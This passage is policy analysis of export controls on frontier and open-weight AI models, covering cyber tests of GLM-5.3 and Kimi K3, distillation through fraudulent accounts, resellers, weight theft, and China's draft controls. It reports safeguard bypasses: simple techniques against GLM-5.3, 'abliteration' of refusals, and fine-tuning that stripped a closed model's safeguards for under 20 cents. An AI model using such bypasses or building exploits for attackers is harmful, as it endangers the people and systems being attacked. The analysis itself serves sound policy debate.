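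The testers switched off the American models' system safeguards to measure their full capabilities. That is the right comparison for someone who has stolen the weights or found a perfect jailbreak. For ordinary subscribers, however, classifiers block many of these requests, while Kimi K3 attempted every kind of attack the testers asked for. A criminal with only subscriber access may therefore find Kimi K3 more useful, even though it is the weaker model. This makes the gap that matters for misuse smaller than the test shows, at least as long as the closed models' safeguards hold.

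The result also depends heavily on the skill tested. National Law Review reports that Kimi K3 that same month became the first Chinese model to top a prominent ranking of coding ability. It placed above Fable 5 and GPT-5.6.

### GLM-5.3

AISI cautioned in July that its figures could not be used to predict whether open models would repeat the jump in cyber ability that Mythos Preview made in April. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 the next month. Anthropic's researchers tested it and concluded that open models had largely caught up with Mythos Preview in five months (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*).

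On ExploitBench, with ten attempts at each flaw, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). That difference is well within chance. Given public information about two known flaws, a smaller version of the model combined them into a working exploit with 20 minutes of human attention and $20.40 of computing.

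Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in warning about open models. But CAISI separately judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far and estimated that it was about four months behind the leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. In tests by the security company Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of 10 in a similar but not identical test. So GLM-5.3 reached the level of a model that Anthropic had considered too dangerous to sell, but the leading closed models were well past that level by then.

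Z.ai held back the weights for about two weeks to finish security checks, screened risky requests, and reserved the most sensitive functions for verified users, according to The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*. Fasano and colleagues still got past the safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attempts using simple techniques, none of which worked on the safeguarded Claude models they tested. A user with a downloaded copy can also remove the pattern of internal activity that accompanies refusals, a technique called abliteration. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) estimates that stripping the safeguards costs a few thousand dollars.

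The largest open models still need a lot of hardware. At two bytes per parameter, Kimi K3 takes up 5.6 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of 70 Nvidia H100 chips. Compression reduces that, and hosting companies offer the model for a fee per query, so the hardware requirement is more of an obstacle to using the model secretly than to using it at all. For many attackers, a cheaper model is enough. At advertised prices, AISI's 32-step attack cost about $85 per attempt with Claude Opus and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so an attacker could make about 71 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Claude.

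An American license requirement for closed models doesn't directly affect this route. The chip controls, including November's rule on rented chips, can slow the training of the next open model, but they can't withdraw one that people have already downloaded.

### Training on the answers

To distill a closed model, a company sends it a large number of prompts and trains its own model to produce similar answers. If the closed model shows its reasoning, the new model can learn the steps as well as the results, which is one reason the leading developers show users only a summary of that reasoning.

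In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale, The Next Web reported. The House committee says the method relies on proxy networks and fraudulent accounts. The most detailed public evidence comes from Anthropic, which said in February that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of those exchanges. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within a day. OpenAI made similar accusations against DeepSeek in a February memo to Congress.

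If each answer averaged 2,000 tokens, the campaign's 16 million answers would total 32 billion tokens, about 0.2 percent of the text Meta used to train Llama 3.1. That is too little to train a frontier model from scratch. But the answers are far more useful per token than ordinary web text, because the company chooses prompts that exercise the skills its model lacks. Even at Fable 5's price of $50 per million output tokens, they would cost only $1.6 million.

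They are most useful in post-training, the stage after pretraining. Post-training has become much more important. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, cites an estimate that its share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing rose from about 5 percent in early 2024 to a projected 55 percent by late 2026.

Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with American counterparts in July, according to Reuters. They have a point, since American companies routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models, and it is not illegal in itself. The American complaint is mainly that the Chinese companies got answers from American models by lying about who they were and breaking terms of service that forbid using the answers to build a competitor.

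Sources disagree about how much distillation explains the narrowing gap. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The House committee reports that "much of" China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, but also that American firms help supply the data on which Chinese models train. Requiring a license for access to closed models would not obviously affect that trade in data.

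The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did so poorly on exploits in cyber tests. This makes sense if closed models refuse to write exploits for strangers, since distillation can't copy answers that those models don't give. But GLM-5.3 did much better a month later. Z.ai says it used the same base model as GLM-5.2 and improved it through longer and more varied reinforcement learning. If that account is complete, a Chinese laboratory reached Mythos Preview's level at exploits mostly through that training. The account may be incomplete, since a company that had also used Claude's answers would have little reason to say so.

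A better test is under way as American developers strengthen their defenses against distillation. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind. A widening gap would suggest that distillation had mattered a good deal. But chip controls have tightened at the same time, so it will be hard to tell whether they or the stronger defenses caused it.

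Developers can make distillation harder by hiding a model's reasoning, looking for accounts that send thousands of similar prompts, and sharing their findings with one another. The House committee also wants to penalize the companies responsible. A license requirement like the one in June would add the threat of an export violation, which might deter intermediaries such as cloud companies and payment processors but is less likely to deter a Beijing laboratory that already uses false names.

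### Resold and disguised accounts

Distillers and attackers who want to use a closed model directly both need accounts, and resellers serve both groups. One network that Anthropic described in February ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation prompts with ordinary customers' requests so that neither stood out.

Resold accounts have the shortest delay of the four routes. They can offer a new model on the day of its release, with everything a legitimate subscriber gets. But the model's safeguards still apply, and the developer can keep a record of every request. The reseller can also read the traffic and may secretly substitute a cheaper model. A criminal looking for neglected servers might accept these drawbacks, but an intelligence service planning an important operation would be revealing its targets to outsiders.

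Developers can make false accounts less valuable by finding them sooner, even if they can't stop every one. A reseller whose accounts last 30 days on average has to open about 670 new ones a day to keep 20,000 running. If the developer finds each account within two days, the reseller needs at least 10,000 new ones a day, each with a plausible name, phone number and payment card. Identity checks make each replacement more expensive. Unlike a restriction on foreigners, these measures also catch resellers who use American names.

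### Stolen weights

An export license controls what an exporter may send, so it does not stop someone from stealing the weights. Nobody can recall a stolen copy, but it will become outdated. A model stolen in December 2026 will probably be behind open-weight models by the end of 2027, though a thief who can also steal its successors could stay ahead.

Two early leaks show how quickly a copy can spread. In early 2023 Meta shared the weights of its first Llama model with approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them online. A year later the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a model. Both developers had shared the weights with people they trusted. The leaks support the security conditions that the January 2025 rule placed on licensed copies, but they also show how much those conditions depend on everyone who holds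 a copy.

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 2 professional hackers looking for easy targets, and level 3 criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders. Level 4 should withstand routine operations by the most capable states, and level 5 should withstand their highest-priority operations.

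The lower levels require roughly what a careful company already does. Higher levels require the developer to keep the weights in very few places, sharply limit which staff can reach them, watch for insiders, and keep the weights encrypted even while the model runs. The top level requires isolated facilities and specially secured hardware, and RAND concluded that reaching it would take years and help from the government's security agencies.

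Only the top two security levels are meant to stop foreign intelligence services, so a developer at level 3 can be well protected against criminals and still lose its weights to the rival that export controls are meant to stop. When Anthropic adopted stricter security in May 2025, it said the new standard was not meant to defeat the most sophisticated state attackers. Public funding or a legal duty to reach level 4 would probably do more to stop such a rival than a rule about exports that developers weren't making.

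### What seven months buys

Suppose a company releases a closed model, and an open-weight model with the same abilities appears seven months later. A perfect control would keep those abilities from foreign attackers for those seven months, and leaks would shorten that time. Once the open-weight model is out, the control would no longer matter for that closed model.

Imagine 100 foreign groups that would misuse the model. Under the perfect control, they go without it for a total of 700 group-months. Now suppose that 30 of them buy resold access from the first day, and that distillation brings the open model forward to June 1. The other 70 groups wait five months, for a total of 350 group-months. Closing the resellers' accounts alone would raise the total to 500, and preventing the distillation alone would raise it to 490. If somebody stole the weights and posted them online on March 1, the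 total would fall to 140, however well the license worked.

Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview is the closest thing to a real trial of such controls. During the head start, Fasano and colleagues write, trusted defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Once defenders fixed a flaw, GLM-5.3's users could not exploit it on updated machines. But Anthropic withheld the model from Americans as well as foreigners and could give defenders abroad access, so the result is weaker evidence about a control that applies only to foreigners.

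Seven months is enough for a browser company to find and fix a flaw and update nearly every user, but far too short for equipment that nobody maintains. After a serious flaw was discovered in the widely used logging program Log4j in 2021, a US government review board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer. In biology, seven months might be enough to improve a classifier, but not to develop and stockpile a vaccine against a new threat.

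Because the closed frontier keeps moving, a control on each new model could keep a military or economic rival about seven months behind for as long as the pattern lasted. The value of that lead depends on what the United States does with it. Qian asked people in Washington who favored a larger lead how far ahead would be far enough, and none had a clear answer. Without a clear answer, officials can justify almost any restriction by saying that it adds a few weeks to the lead.

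### China's draft controls

The calculation assumes that Chinese companies will keep publishing their best models, which may change. On October 16, 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to its list of controlled exports, many of them related to AI, and gave the public a month to comment. ChinaTalk (2026) explains that the draft would require a license to export the core technology of a large model, including its weights, if the model meets any of three tests:

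- it took at least 10^26 operations to train
- it has at least two trillion parameters
- it ranks among the top ten in the world on measures such as performance, usage, safety or training efficiency

The first number is the same as the American threshold. The ministry said it had referred to international practice, but a few weeks later the United States removed that threshold from its own export list. The compute threshold alone would not cover any known Chinese model yet, since the largest known Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10^25 operations. The parameter test covers four recent models, including Kimi K3. It is better suited to Chinese laboratories because they save computing power by building very large models that use only a small fraction of their parameters for each token. A company could avoid the parameter test by stopping at 1.9 trillion parameters, but it would also have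 to stay out of every top-ten list to avoid the controls. GLM-5.3's successor might be covered on its cyber scores alone.

The Chinese draft exempts weights that are already public, so nobody needs a license for the current GLM or Kimi models. Its effect on future releases is less certain. The American rule of January 2025 exempted any model once its developer had published it, but the Chinese draft may treat publishing the weights as an export. An interim registration system, which took effect immediately, includes a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk reads as a possible reference to open releases. The draft also gives companies a reason to publish large models before the final rule.

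If Beijing refused licenses for the strongest models, an American control on closed models would stay effective for longer. If the next-best open developers trailed the frontier by twelve months, for instance, the delay would grow from seven months to twelve. The floating threshold in the January 2025 rule, which rose with the best published model, would have risen more slowly for the same reason. The longer delay would affect criminals and smaller states but not the Chinese government, which could still use models that its companies kept at home.

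Allies would also lose some protection against American cutoffs. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend open weights for that protection, but had already warned in August that it was more politically exposed than people assume. A hospital group that moved from Fable to GLM to escape Washington's decisions could have to wait for Beijing to license its next upgrade.

A complete stop seems unlikely, though. The House committee notes that China's State Council has directed the construction of an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and refusing most licenses would undo that policy. The ministry more likely wants the power to hold back particular models, and wants to know what companies are sending abroad before deciding how to use it.

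### Should Washington control open weights too?

When the January 2025 rule came out, Axios reported that Americans for Responsible Innovation and similar groups wanted controls to cover open models as well, which would address the American side of the gap. BIS could try this by narrowing the exclusion for published technology.

The argument for restricting open-weight releases is that nobody can recall published weights, so it makes little sense to regulate a subscription more strictly than a permanent free copy. But while BIS can stop an American company from publishing, the strongest open models come from Chinese companies, over which it has little control. A ban that covered only American releases would remove the alternatives to GLM and Kimi while leaving those two available. The House committee instead recommends building competitive American open models.

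Gomes goes further and argues that restricting open weights can make the world less safe. Most countries can't train their own frontier models. By one count Gomes cites, only 39 countries have public cloud regions, and 30 of those offer the chips AI needs. If countries that can't train their own models lose access to open ones and get nothing in return, Gomes expects their users to turn to informal channels, foreign cloud services and suppliers outside Western rules, where nobody can see what they do.

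The evidence for this is mixed. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69 percent of organizations knew or suspected that employees were using banned AI tools. Both examples show that people evade restrictions, but not that the evasion does more harm than the restrictions prevent. The survey also tells us little about people building malware, since it covers employees using banned tools at work. Governments already have trouble monitoring downloaded models, so they lose little oversight when a user moves from a private copy of one model to a private copy of another.

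Gomes also argues that restrictions on open weights miss the underlying problem, because researchers have removed the safeguards from a closed model too. They did so in 2024 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, using ten training examples and spending less than 20 cents. But OpenAI could respond by screening the examples or closing the service, and the publisher of an open model could do neither. The experiment is therefore a good reason to regulate fine-tuning services, but only weak support for treating open and closed models alike.

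Gomes proposes hardware safeguards instead of restrictions. Chips would record and certify what they run, uncertified jobs would face limits on computing power, and an international body loosely modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would oversee the system. This could help with large training runs and large deployments, which need thousands of chips in known places. It would do much less about small models on ordinary computers or chips already in use. Gomes accepts that old hardware and civil liberties are serious problems for the plan. China would also have to build the same features into its own chips.

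A narrower rule would require independent testing before anyone in the United States publishes the weights of a near-frontier model. It would let the government delay publication if the model could build complete exploits that no open model could yet produce. This would reverse the approach of the August framework, which reviews only closed models. The delay would protect people only until a foreign laboratory published an equivalent model, which took about five months in the case of Mythos Preview's exploit skills.
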